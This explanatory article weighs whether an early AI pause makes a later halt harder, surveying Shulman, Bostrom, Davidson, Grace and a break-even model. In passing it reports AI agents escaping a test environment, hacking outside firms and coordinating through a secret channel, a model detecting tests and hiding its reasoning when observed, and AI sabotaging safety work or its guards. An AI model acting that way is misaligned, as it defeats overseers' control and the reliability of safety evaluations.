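# Does pausing AI too early make a later halt harder?

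## What an early pause is said to use up

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train more capable systems every year, and some people who study the risks think the companies or their governments may one day have to halt this work. They disagree about when to ask for a pause. Carl Shulman, who researches how superhuman AI might affect economies and governments, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a late pause would achieve much more than an early one, and that an early pause might forfeit the chance of another when more is at stake. Holly Elmore, who organises protests against AI companies, wants campaigners to take the demand for a pause to the public now. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) reports her reasoning that people in most Western countries already dislike AI and want to stop it, so a democracy is a good place to ask. Both Shulman and Elmore think AI could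 escape human control, but their camps disagree about whether pausing once makes it harder to pause again.

### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is a stop to training or releasing more capable AI systems, after which developers expect to resume. A halt is a stop that governments or developers impose once they judge AI acutely dangerous and keep in place until they judge it safe to go on. Some opponents of an early pause, including Shulman, fear that it would use up the chance to stop later, when stopping would do more good. Others object for other reasons, such as that a pause would let less careful rivals catch up or would hold back safety research.

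In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI provided an example in July 2026, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. In a coordinated pause, all leading developers or states stop together. Most recent proposals aim for coordination because, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) say, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

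A conditional pause is an advance commitment to stop if AI reaches a stated threshold of capability or danger. It can be unilateral or coordinated. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that the companies building the most capable models all stop if tests find dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The survey shows support for the principle but gives little indication of whether the same experts would agree that a particular test result was dangerous enough.

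Since the summer of 2026, "pacing" has become common as a weaker alternative to "pause". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses it to mean slower progress in the most capable AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He distinguishes this from a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

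### Why some months would count for more than others

The argument about timing depends on a forecast about AI research. AI systems already write software, analyse experiments and help to build their successors. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that if these systems could produce the next generation with little human help, each generation would speed up work on the next, and gains could compound much faster than they do today. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

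A month's pause delays what follows by about a month whenever it comes, but it adds proportionally more to a short period of work than to a long one. Suppose AI goes from a useful assistant to something beyond human control within two months. A four-month pause at that stage would triple the time for testing and securing the systems involved, while the same pause during the ten years before would lengthen that period by about 3%. Shulman reasons this way when he compares having two months for such work with having six months or two years. He adds that during this period an AI might work against the people guarding it by hacking the servers it runs on and undermining safety measures.

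A later pause would also give researchers more advanced systems to experiment on, which Alexander notes makes alignment research go better. This research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on most accounts the main purpose of a pause is to let it catch up. Alexander also reports limited evidence on the other side. The handful of alignment researchers he asked in 2023 said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

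The months that matter most may also be the hardest time to pause AI development. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, calls this period "crunch time" and discussed it in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to the interview's published introduction, competitive pressure during a loop of self-improvement "could be irresistible". If so, people who save their one request for a pause until crunch time may find that nobody will risk agreeing to it.

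What counts as early has also become less clear. Shulman was talking about a stage he placed in the future. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company, and that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. Someone who opposed a pause in 2023 because of Shulman's argument could favour one now if they accept Amodei's description.

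### Lead, willingness and credibility

When people say that an early pause "uses up" a later one, they can have three different losses in mind.

One thing an early pause is said to use up is a developer's lead over its rivals. A company two years ahead of its nearest dangerous competitor can stop for almost two years and still be in front. If it has already used six months of that lead on an earlier pause, it has a year and a half left. In practice, the loss is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how far behind the rivals are. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that published the best-known call for a pause, said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months is too short for others to catch up. A coordinated pause would avoid the loss if everyone kept to it.

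An early pause is also said to use up the willingness of the public and of governments to accept sacrifices. A pause delays products, profits and perhaps medical treatments, and somebody has to defend those delays to the people who suffer them. This takes political capital, meaning the support, trust and goodwill that let advocates or governments impose a burdensome measure. On the pessimistic view, a society has a limited amount of it for stopping AI, and a pause that seems needless in hindsight leaves less for a later halt. Even a treaty that every state observed, which would keep all the leads intact, could exhaust voters' patience in every state.

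The remaining loss is credibility, which people who warn about AI can lose even without a pause. If scientists say that AI is about to become dangerous and several quiet years follow, people may discount the next warning, even if it is correct. This is called the false-alarm effect.

Shulman said that a pause, "especially a voluntary pause", might give up the opportunity for later ones, and his remark fits more than one of these. A careful company that stops by choice loses ground to careless ones, which is a loss of lead. But he was also talking about a society's willingness to pause and about the political momentum that clear evidence would create. The distinction matters because an agreement among rivals would answer an objection about lead but not one about public patience. This section is about willingness and credibility, and discusses lead only where it affects them.

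### Asking for a pause and imposing one

Much of the argument about early pauses conflates two acts with different risks. A government that imposes a pause burdens people, which directly reduces their willingness to accept another. If the pause covers only some developers, it also reduces their lead over the rest. The government must also decide when to end the pause. In the debate that Alexander describes, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might last far longer than its designers intended, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and restrictions on genetic engineering as supposedly temporary measures that became permanent.

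A failed request for a pause has none of these effects, because training continues. But the people who asked may lose credibility. They may also cause countermobilisation, in which opponents organise in response to a policy or a demand for one. A company that had ignored AI policy might hire lobbyists once a pause is on the agenda, and would still have them when someone later asked for a halt.

A failed request for a pause can also bring gains, such as making the next request more familiar. Within days of publishing its letter, the Future of Life Institute claimed that the letter was already helping to "channel the political will" for regulation, and it cited a call by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, for governments to adopt global rules on AI ethics. However, the institute was judging its own campaign, and it did so too soon to show a lasting effect.

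Negotiating a treaty is a step between asking for a pause and imposing one. Alexander points out that governments could start work on a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries joined. Opening talks would then commit nobody to a one-sided pause, unless the talks created so much momentum that governments signed a bad treaty. The argument that China would never agree is therefore a much weaker objection to opening talks than to signing a treaty without China.

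### Alexander's five kinds of proposal

Alexander's essay followed a written debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. All the debaters thought AI was dangerous, and they more or less agreed on what a successful pause would require. Participating governments would ban frontier models, enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and refuse to export those chips to countries that had not joined. The debaters disagreed about whether this could work and when to do it, and Alexander sorted them into five groups.

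A Simple Pause means asking companies to stop for six months, or somewhat longer, starting now. Alexander found that the organisers could not get anyone to defend it, though many of the participants had signed the letter asking for it. Companies might need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. A pause would also barely slow improvements in computer chips, so developers could catch up in a single jump when the pause ended. This problem is called compute overhang, and it worries people who think gradual progress is safer because it lets engineers find faults in weaker systems first.

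The Surgical Pause would also be short, but it would start just before AI becomes dangerous. Its supporters want to start as late as is safe, because alignment research gains most from advanced models, and to pause for as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. In theory, the leading company could do this alone. The weakness, Alexander says, is that people may not know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters respond by proposing cautious guesses about both. Alexander's case for waiting rests on the benefits to alignment research and the lead over rivals. The claim about political capital adds that an early pause would exhaust the public's patience, which he does not argue.

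A Regulatory Pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to examine new frontier models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. David Manheim proposed a version of this. Alexander expects such an agency to be far too cautious by ordinary standards, but thinks people who fear for humanity's survival might accept that caution.

Supporters of a Total Stop, whom Rob Bensinger represented in the debate, think advanced AI could deceive any regulator or be too dangerous to test. Alexander thinks a total stop might gain a few decades before better methods and cheaper hardware let people train powerful systems on a laptop. Nora Belrose, who argued for the last position, No Pause, predicted that a pause would push research into illegal laboratories and less careful countries, and that the question of when to lift it would become a culture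 war with little connection to the state of safety research.

Elmore told Alexander that he had relied too much on opponents of pausing when he distinguished a mere pause from a regulatory one. She said campaigners like her mostly want a long pause, in which alignment research might succeed or governments might put effective rules in place. A six-month pause that starts too early ends before the critical stage, whereas an early pause that lasted would still be in force when that stage would otherwise have arrived. The danger for a long pause is that it loses support before then.

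### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people had signed it a year later, according to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*.
- May 2023: leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a single sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and made no mention of a pause.
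- October 2025: signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, eventually more than 71,000 of them, called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans, to last until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
- July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary.
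- September 2026: state legislators, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the leading companies to pace development together.
- September 2026: Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities, and Altman said that he agreed, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

Only the March 2023 letter called for companies to stop training their next models immediately, so it is the closest example on record of the premature call that Shulman warns against. Any harm to later calls could have appeared in the more than three years since.

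## The case for saving the pause for later

Carl Shulman did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, though he considers himself a supporter of the one-sentence statement about extinction that followed in May. He told 80,000 Hours that many people supported the statement but not the letter, and that a major reason was the question of what would happen during the pause. The letter suggested that governments could use the time to plan regulation. Shulman argued that extra time does more to make AI safer, help governments regulate it or prevent geopolitical disasters when AI is more powerful, and more still when it is improving quickly. He expects both conditions to hold once AI can automate AI research.

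Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. The philosopher William MacAskill would rather pause after AI reaches human level than now. Tom Davidson, who has modelled how quickly AI could speed up its own development, thinks a pause would accomplish much more once AI can help with the work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an early book on superintelligence, favours reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. All three would accept some kind of pause, but they disagree with people who want one immediately about what it would achieve and what it would use up.

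### What a pause would be for

Shulman's question came up again in September 2026, in an exchange between US senator Bernie Sanders and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he described as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. He was responding to the July incident at OpenAI and quoted Patel's account of how the company's agents had organised themselves through a secret channel.

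Patel objected to the use of his words. He wrote that pausing right now "would increase the risk of AI takeover" and that anyone who proposes a pause should be able to answer the question "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. The aim would be to make sure that the AIs about to start the explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that a worldwide pause could be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime.

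Patel's question is difficult for people who see a pause as time to prepare, because they have to name work that researchers can do now and that will still matter later. It is less of a problem for Sanders, who doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* dates his bill with Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, to 23 September. If the aim is never to build the technology, a pause needs no research programme to justify it. But a permanent ban has to keep its support through every later election, so exhausting the public's patience is a greater worry for a ban than for a six-month pause.

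Sanders also doubted that waiting would bring a better opportunity. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July incident and was not sure the world would get another warning shot before it was too late. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to act. Patel had studied the same incident and thought it was still too early to stop. Evidence of danger will not settle when to pause unless people also agree on what the pause should accomplish.

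### Why the same months could be worth more later

Shulman's main reason for waiting is the speed of events near the critical stage, while Bostrom focuses on what researchers will be able to study by then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bostrom doesn't define precisely but which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and deployment.

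During Phase 1, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and theories about designs that nobody has built yet. In Phase 2, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects it to shrink quickly because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years before becoming very slow.

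An extra month therefore adds the most safety at the start of Phase 2. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in the model begins there and lasts some months or a few years. In several scenarios it is also best to go faster beforehand, to reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would take five years by default, and the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

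Bostrom's pauses are short because he judges delay by its effect on people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, could reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. On those figures, launching at once would lengthen the average life even with a 97% risk of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than the current 40. People who also count future generations could accept far longer delays, as Bostrom argued in 2003. The windfall depends on the rates of progress he assumes for each phase, not on this choice of ethics. He gives reasons for those rates but no measurements.

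Faster safety work also shortens the best delay. In a simpler version of the model, where safety improves at a constant rate and the starting risk is 20%, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 3.2 years if researchers remove a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and about 1.3 years if they remove nine-tenths. A late pause could therefore be shorter as well as more useful, and a shorter pause would require less of the public.

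Davidson guessed that a pause for work such as making AI systems better at philosophy and finding safe ways to build AIs that want to do good would plausibly be 10 times as beneficial if it came when AI could already help significantly. He was discussing MacAskill's concern that humanity could survive and still have a future far short of what it might be. Given a choice between an international pause now and one in two years, he would take the later one. He also thought that almost nothing useful would have come from a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4, though the alignment researchers whom Alexander asked saw plenty to do.

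The tenfold figure depends on AI being good at the work researchers need done. A critic of Davidson's view replied that AI may improve faster at mathematics, coding and persuasion than at philosophy and long-term strategy, where training data are scarce and feedback is slow. If so, a late pause might begin with AIs that produce convincing but mistaken arguments about the questions researchers most need to answer. Davidson thought AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far, but he agreed that they could not speed up work they could not do properly. A related problem in alignment research is that the AI helping with it could also be trying to undermine it.

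### How an early pause could forfeit a later one

Shulman expects political support to grow once there is clear evidence of what AI can do. Threats of an AI takeover, or of AI undermining nuclear deterrence, would then be much easier to take seriously. Governments might agree to a request they would have refused before there was cause for alarm. This is a reason to wait even if asking early would do no harm.

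Shulman's most detailed explanation of how an early pause could forfeit a later one is that developers who pause could lose their lead. If only the companies whose chief executives signed the extinction statement paused, the companies least worried about the danger would gain influence and standing. The same could happen among states. The United States and its allies lead in semiconductors, and a unilateral pause would shift influence to countries that did not take part. The shift would be larger if the pause covered only the training of large models, as the 2023 letter proposed, and left everyone free to build chip factories and server farms.

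The race would then be closer when the critical period arrived. Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress during that period. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large international blocs, with the leader far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He considers a close race among companies the worst case.

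He says much less about how a pause would make the public less willing to accept another. People who cite him for the view that society will tolerate only one pause are relying on the least developed part of his argument. He said he might think differently about a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers, which seemed to him "much more suitable". That exception also fits the concern about lead.

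Bostrom also thinks the danger depends on who does the pausing. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to pause once AGI is possible, using up its lead. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could outlast its usefulness, especially if it came from a mass movement that stigmatised superintelligence rather than from officials weighing practical risks. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent because it would stop development everywhere.

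An early unilateral stop would put Bostrom's preferred kind of pause at risk, because both would use the same lead. He writes that nobody can be sure who is ahead and that the gap is already a few months at most. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were close, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

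### What a pause costs in goodwill

Shulman's argument about political capital would apply even if an early pause were mildly useful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, described it as a search for an "efficient bundle" of policies, and Shulman accepted the description. On this view, whatever the general level of concern, the people most worried about AI should look for policies that improve safety a great deal and irritate everyone else as little as possible. A six-month moratorium infuriates people who want the benefits of AI quickly, and its effect on safety is small or uncertain.

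Shulman treated whether to use political capital on a pause as a separate question from how he would vote in a referendum that required none. He thought the 2023 proposal was probably bad on its merits, so he saw no reason to use political capital on it. Even if it were good, he would put it "quite far down the list" of things to ask of policymakers. He ranked intense work on alignment above it, along with giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies and limit disastrous corner-cutting. Some of these measures would also reduce the risk of AI-assisted coups, misinformation or bioterrorism, so people who doubt that AI could take over would also have a reason to support them.

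Shulman also liked an American executive order that made developers report on the training of powerful new models. It let the government watch for danger without slowing progress much or giving up the option of a later pause. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This less disruptive measure therefore did not last until the period when Shulman wanted it in place, and a comparison of policies ought to consider how easily a later government can undo each one.

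Slower AI progress has also become easier to ask for since the interview, now that Amodei and Altman have endorsed it. By Wiblin's test, coordinated pacing could now be a reasonable request even if a moratorium is still too much to ask.

### Limited chips

Davidson said he had normally thought of pausing as like having a limited number of gambling chips and deciding when to bet them. He thought this view was reasonable for anyone who worries that irresponsible developers will catch up. It also fits the worry that people alive today may lose their chance of a longer life if AI arrives too late.

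Comparing pauses to chips assumes that using one leaves fewer for later. Davidson's critic asked why there could be only one pause, since a first might create the infrastructure and precedent for another, and researchers could use it to build better-aligned AIs that would help during the next. Davidson conceded that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but worried that it could make one less likely if people saw nothing concretely useful come of it. To avoid that, an early pause would need a task that researchers could complete, and whose value the public could see, before it ended.

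He was more sympathetic to campaigning than the gambling comparison suggests. He hesitated to say "pause now" because he thought another policy might be much more effective, but he supported efforts to bring a pause closer, since the world was far from having one and might well need one within two years. He also saw some merit in Elmore's point that arguing over the exact date could make any pause less likely.

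Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several concern the chance of acting later:

- A pause comes too early, and people conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help.
- Governments and companies ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, which discredits the people who gave the warning.
- The campaign provokes supporters of AI, and leading companies and authorities close ranks to play down the risk, while safety researchers lose funding and influence.
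- Agitation polarises attitudes to AI so badly that institutions can no longer pass carefully designed rules.

A campaign for a pause could lead to discredit, pushback and polarisation even if it never achieves one, so these risks matter when deciding whether to call for a pause as well as whether to impose one. Bostrom calls the dangers on his list plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. He also says a failed campaign could help, because funders might give more to safety work as a more acceptable alternative to a pause, and the world might prepare more seriously for AGI.

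In a published reply to Bostrom's paper, one writer accepted that a pause in 2023 might have seemed pointless in hindsight but thought this unlikely for a pause in 2026. The writer did not say why, but one possible reason is that the feared systems were still hypothetical in 2023, whereas a pause after the July 2026 incident would have the obvious first task of securing the environments where companies test their agents. The writer also argued that AI companies were already playing down the risk and that campaigners for a pause were not to blame for this. If opponents would organise anyway, a campaign is responsible only for the extra opposition it creates.

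### How much time is left to wait

Saving a pause makes sense only if a later moment would be better. Shulman would pause when AI automates AI research, and researchers disagree about how far that has gone. METR reported on Anthropic's progress in November 2026 and guessed that AI was responsible for most of its current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a Noahpinion post, points out that the report relies on Anthropic's own measure of AI capability and on data that outsiders cannot check. The post also sets out the case made by sceptics such as Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that further acceleration would require exponentially more computing power and money.

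In September, Patel opposed pausing. He has since predicted that by 2030 AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game. Paul Christiano thinks the danger could be much closer (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Christiano co-invented a training technique that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He told Patel in an interview that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (quoted in thezvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

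Christiano agrees with Shulman that the ability to stop will matter most later, but he would probably slow down now. He wants companies and governments to use the time to build the security, governance and risk management that a later stop would require. He fears that without better security, thieves could steal a very powerful system, or the techniques behind it, from a company that had delayed its release. A less careful rival might then catch up in a single step, and the pause would have achieved very little. He also doubts that current methods of assessing risk would detect in time that people were losing control of AI. If he is right, people who wait without preparing may find a later pause much less useful than they expected.

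### A break-even model

A simple calculation shows how much future willingness an early pause could use up and still be worthwhile. The model is illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let an early pause be worth 1 unit of safety, and let an equally long late pause be worth k units. Let p₀ be the chance of a late pause if there is no early one, and p₁ the chance if there is. Skipping the early pause then has an expected value of p₀k, while taking it has an expected value of 1 + p₁k. The early pause pays if

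p₀ − p₁ < 1/k.

With Davidson's guess of k = 10, an early pause is worth taking if it lowers the chance of a late pause by less than 10 percentage points. If that chance would be 40% without an early pause, it has to stay above 30% with one.

The case for saving the pause requires some confidence that governments or companies would use it at the critical moment, under intense competition. If a late pause would have only an 8% chance of happening without an early one, the early pause is worthwhile at k = 10 even if it rules out the late one entirely. Someone can therefore accept everything Shulman says about the value of late months and still favour an early pause because they think a late one is very unlikely.

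The model also assumes that an early pause has positive value in itself, which favors pausing early. Shulman thought the 2023 proposal was probably harmful in itself. If an early pause is worth −0.5 and k is 10, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a late pause by more than 5 percentage points.

A call for a pause usually fails, so its expected direct benefit is smaller than that of a pause itself. If a campaign has a 5% chance of bringing about an early pause, that benefit is 0.05, and the most the campaign can lower the chance of a late pause without doing more harm than good becomes 0.05/k. Here p₁ is the chance of a late pause after the call, averaged over success and failure. At k = 10, the limit is half a percentage point. If a successful call would lower the chance by the full 10 points, the expected reduction from success alone would be 5% of 10 points, which reaches the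 limit. The call would then be worthwhile only if failure made a later pause more likely.

| Value of a late pause (k) | Largest loss an early pause can justify | Largest loss a call with a 5% chance can justify | Largest loss an early pause can justify if people have a 50% chance of recognising the critical moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 1 point | 40 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 0.5 points | 20 points |
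| 20 | 5 points | 0.25 points | 10 points |

No poll could detect a half-point change in the chance of some future pause, so neither campaigners nor their critics can show whether a campaign has exceeded the limit. When a call for a pause is unlikely to succeed, the decision to make it depends almost entirely on how asking affects the chance of a later pause, and hardly at all on how much good the requested pause would do.

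These limits assume that people will know when the critical moment has come. Let r be the chance that they recognise it in time, and let p₀ and p₁ now be the chances of a pause if they do. A late pause then happens with probability rp₀ or rp₁, and the early pause pays if

p₀ − p₁ < 1/(rk).

At k = 10, the limit doubles to 20 points if the chance of recognising the moment, r, is 50%, and rises to 50 points if it is 20%. For the call with a 5% chance of success, the limits are 1 point and 2.5 points. There is reason to think r could be well below 1. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he assumes that a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe would pass a given test four times out of five. He expects such tests to be better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

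An early pause could also make the late one more valuable, as Christiano hopes. Suppose better security raises k from 8 to 10. With p₀ at 40%, waiting is worth 3.2 units, and the early pause is better than waiting as long as p₁ stays above 22%, a drop of up to 18 points. If k had stayed at 8, the limit would be 12.5 points.

If p₁ is higher than p₀, the argument for saving the pause reverses, because an early pause has value of its own and also makes the more valuable late pause more likely. A large k, which was a reason for caution about early pauses, now strengthens the case for taking one. With k = 10, an early pause that raised the chance of a late one by 5 points would be worth 1.5 units, or half a unit if it did nothing for safety while it lasted.

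## The case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace expects an early pause to make a later one more likely, which would be a reason to pause now rather than wait. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Grace (2026), in *ai pause the case for asap*, answers people who want a pause eventually but not yet. She says they give four reasons for waiting: safety researchers could study more advanced AI during a late pause, society has a limited amount of "pausing credit", the public might turn against safety measures if a pause seemed needless, and today's models aren't dangerous.

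She considers her replies at least as likely to be true:

- Stopping takes time, and AI goes on becoming more dangerous while people work out how to stop it.
- A first pause would make a second much more likely, because it would create the means to pause and show that pausing is possible.
- Many people dislike AI but feel unable to affect it, and the sight of institutions changing its course would rouse them.
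- Nobody can tell how dangerous new models are, and the point at which people are certain of the danger is very late to begin.

Grace gives no evidence for these claims in her short post. Most of the scrutiny came from commenters, many of them on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk.

### How quickly governments could stop

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to ban Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. A commenter on Grace's post asked whether this was evidence against her claim that stopping takes a long time. The commenter argued that after a frightening incident, the government could tell the big American companies to stop development and settle the details later, and that this might achieve 80% of what a carefully designed pause would. A deal with China would take longer, because American officials would have to convince China of the risks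 and both sides would have to agree on monitoring. But the commenter doubted that China would catch up entirely in that time.

Others replied that restricting a model's release does not stop a company from developing the next one. One called a pause in deployment alone "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought such a pause would be roughly neutral for safety, because it would slightly weaken the incentive to build new models but greatly reduce outside scrutiny of models companies keep to themselves.

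A treaty is the slowest route to a pause. One commenter expected campaigners to spend years winning support and working out details such as how to track chips. Governments would then negotiate, negotiate again when the first round failed, and agree to a pause that would start two years later. Another commenter noted that some of the most careful forecasts give a substantial chance that AI will be capable of taking over within about two years, so even if people start working for a pause today, it might come barely in time.

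The Fable ban makes an emergency order to a few American companies easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence about how quickly governments could agree on a treaty. The commenter who raised the ban also agreed with Grace that people should build political will now.

### Whether a first pause would help with a second

Grace thinks a first pause would leave behind the laws, monitoring, verification and agreements that governments need to order a pause and check that everyone complies. She thinks it would also weaken the belief that a pause is impossible, which she considers a major obstacle to support.

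One commenter thought the main obstacle was that few people expect AI to be powerful enough to be dangerous soon, though this was changing rapidly. They expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away, and pointed out that pause machinery would be useful even if governments built it without pausing. Governments can therefore get much of the practical benefit that Grace describes without a pause, but they would have to actually stop something to prove that a pause is possible.

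The Fable ban showed on a small scale how people might react to a pause. In the livestream *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a YouTube channel about the risk of AI catastrophe, welcomed the ban as a precedent, although he thought the government had acted clumsily and for bad motives. Prakash Narayanan, on the same livestream, agreed that the technology industry had been deluded to think itself untouchable. But he worried that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, and would make people in the industry mistrust the government. A badly handled pause could show that pausing is possible but still make companies less willing to cooperate with the next one.

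A commenter on Grace's post thought an early pause was about as likely to lower the chance of a later pause as to raise it. The commenter feared a "bad" pause, such as a unilateral one that let China catch up, or one so early that powerful opponents could rightly say it had done little to reduce the immediate risk. Other commenters disagreed about whether Covid restrictions had left countries better prepared for another pandemic or more resistant to new restrictions.

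The campaign group PauseAI accepts part of this objection in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, which says that politicians would probably adopt a compromise, and that this could be worse than no pause at all. A national pause, or a badly enforced international one, might let less careful developers reach AGI first. PauseAI's remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants, but this would give campaigners little control once legislators started bargaining.

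Several commenters complained that Grace had not said what kind of pause she meant. She could have meant a limit on the computing power used for training, or one country's moratorium on data centres. A real law might also exempt intelligence agencies or leave unclear when the pause should end. One reader defended her by treating the post as a question about whether people have a good reason to delay whatever pause they would support later. This is a fair challenge to someone who wants a treaty eventually. Dwarkesh Patel has an answer, because he wants to use the pause to work on AIs that are about to start an intelligence explosion, and those AIs may not exist yet.

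PauseAI makes a more specific proposal. It would pause the development of large, general models that have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or are expected to be more capable than GPT-4. It would permit some training runs if developers could show they were safe. These limits are out of date, because companies now sell models far more capable than GPT-4. The rule would stop developers from building new models even if they were weaker than some already on the market.

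Another commenter objected to the phrase "pausing credit". The commenter wrote that people who say "we" can pause for only a few months usually mean that a developer is a few months ahead of its rivals. The commenter knew nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only that long. Grace's replies do little to answer the concern about a developer's lead. But the objection doesn't apply to everyone she disagrees with, since Bostrom and Davidson also worry about whether the public would accept another pause.

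### A public that feels powerless

Grace thinks the public "substantially hates AI" but has accepted the story that technological progress is unstoppable. One commenter questioned whether people hate AI, since AI apps have topped the app-store charts for years. But downloads are poor evidence about support for a pause, because people can use a product and still want its makers to slow down.

Another possible reason so few people act on their dislike is that other issues matter more to them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want companies to develop AI more carefully, but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. If people are inactive because they feel powerless, a successful pause could rouse them by showing that they have influence. If they mostly have more pressing concerns, an alarming incident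 might do more to rouse them.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that incidents can do a lot to raise public concern about AI. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed why the attack had reached the public when years of talk about extinction had not. Jasmine Sun, a writer on the panel, thought concern about the attack had merged with existing anger about data centres. On her account, people became more active without first seeing a pause succeed. The earlier warnings may still have helped people understand the attack.

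In November, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also rejected the view that involving the public is very dangerous. She writes that some of her acquaintances seem to imagine the public as a wild god that somebody might awaken, with highly unpredictable results. Sun described similar doubts among the more technocratic safety advocates, who had hesitated to approach Bernie Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and had argued over whether a mass movement would be destructive. By September the public was already paying attention, so whether to involve it was no longer entirely up to them.

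### Waiting until the danger is certain

Grace thinks some current models are already somewhat dangerous, and that people who wait until they are confident of this will act much too late. Tests of Astra, an OpenAI model, illustrate why it is hard to be confident. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

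A commenter on Grace's post argued that to stop at the last possible moment, developers would have to know, before building their next model, that it would destroy civilisation and that their current one was safe. If they had already built the next model, they would have to contain it. The commenter thought each of these about 10% likely. This is a strong objection to waiting for certainty, but someone who planned to stop at the first serious evidence of danger would need to know much less.

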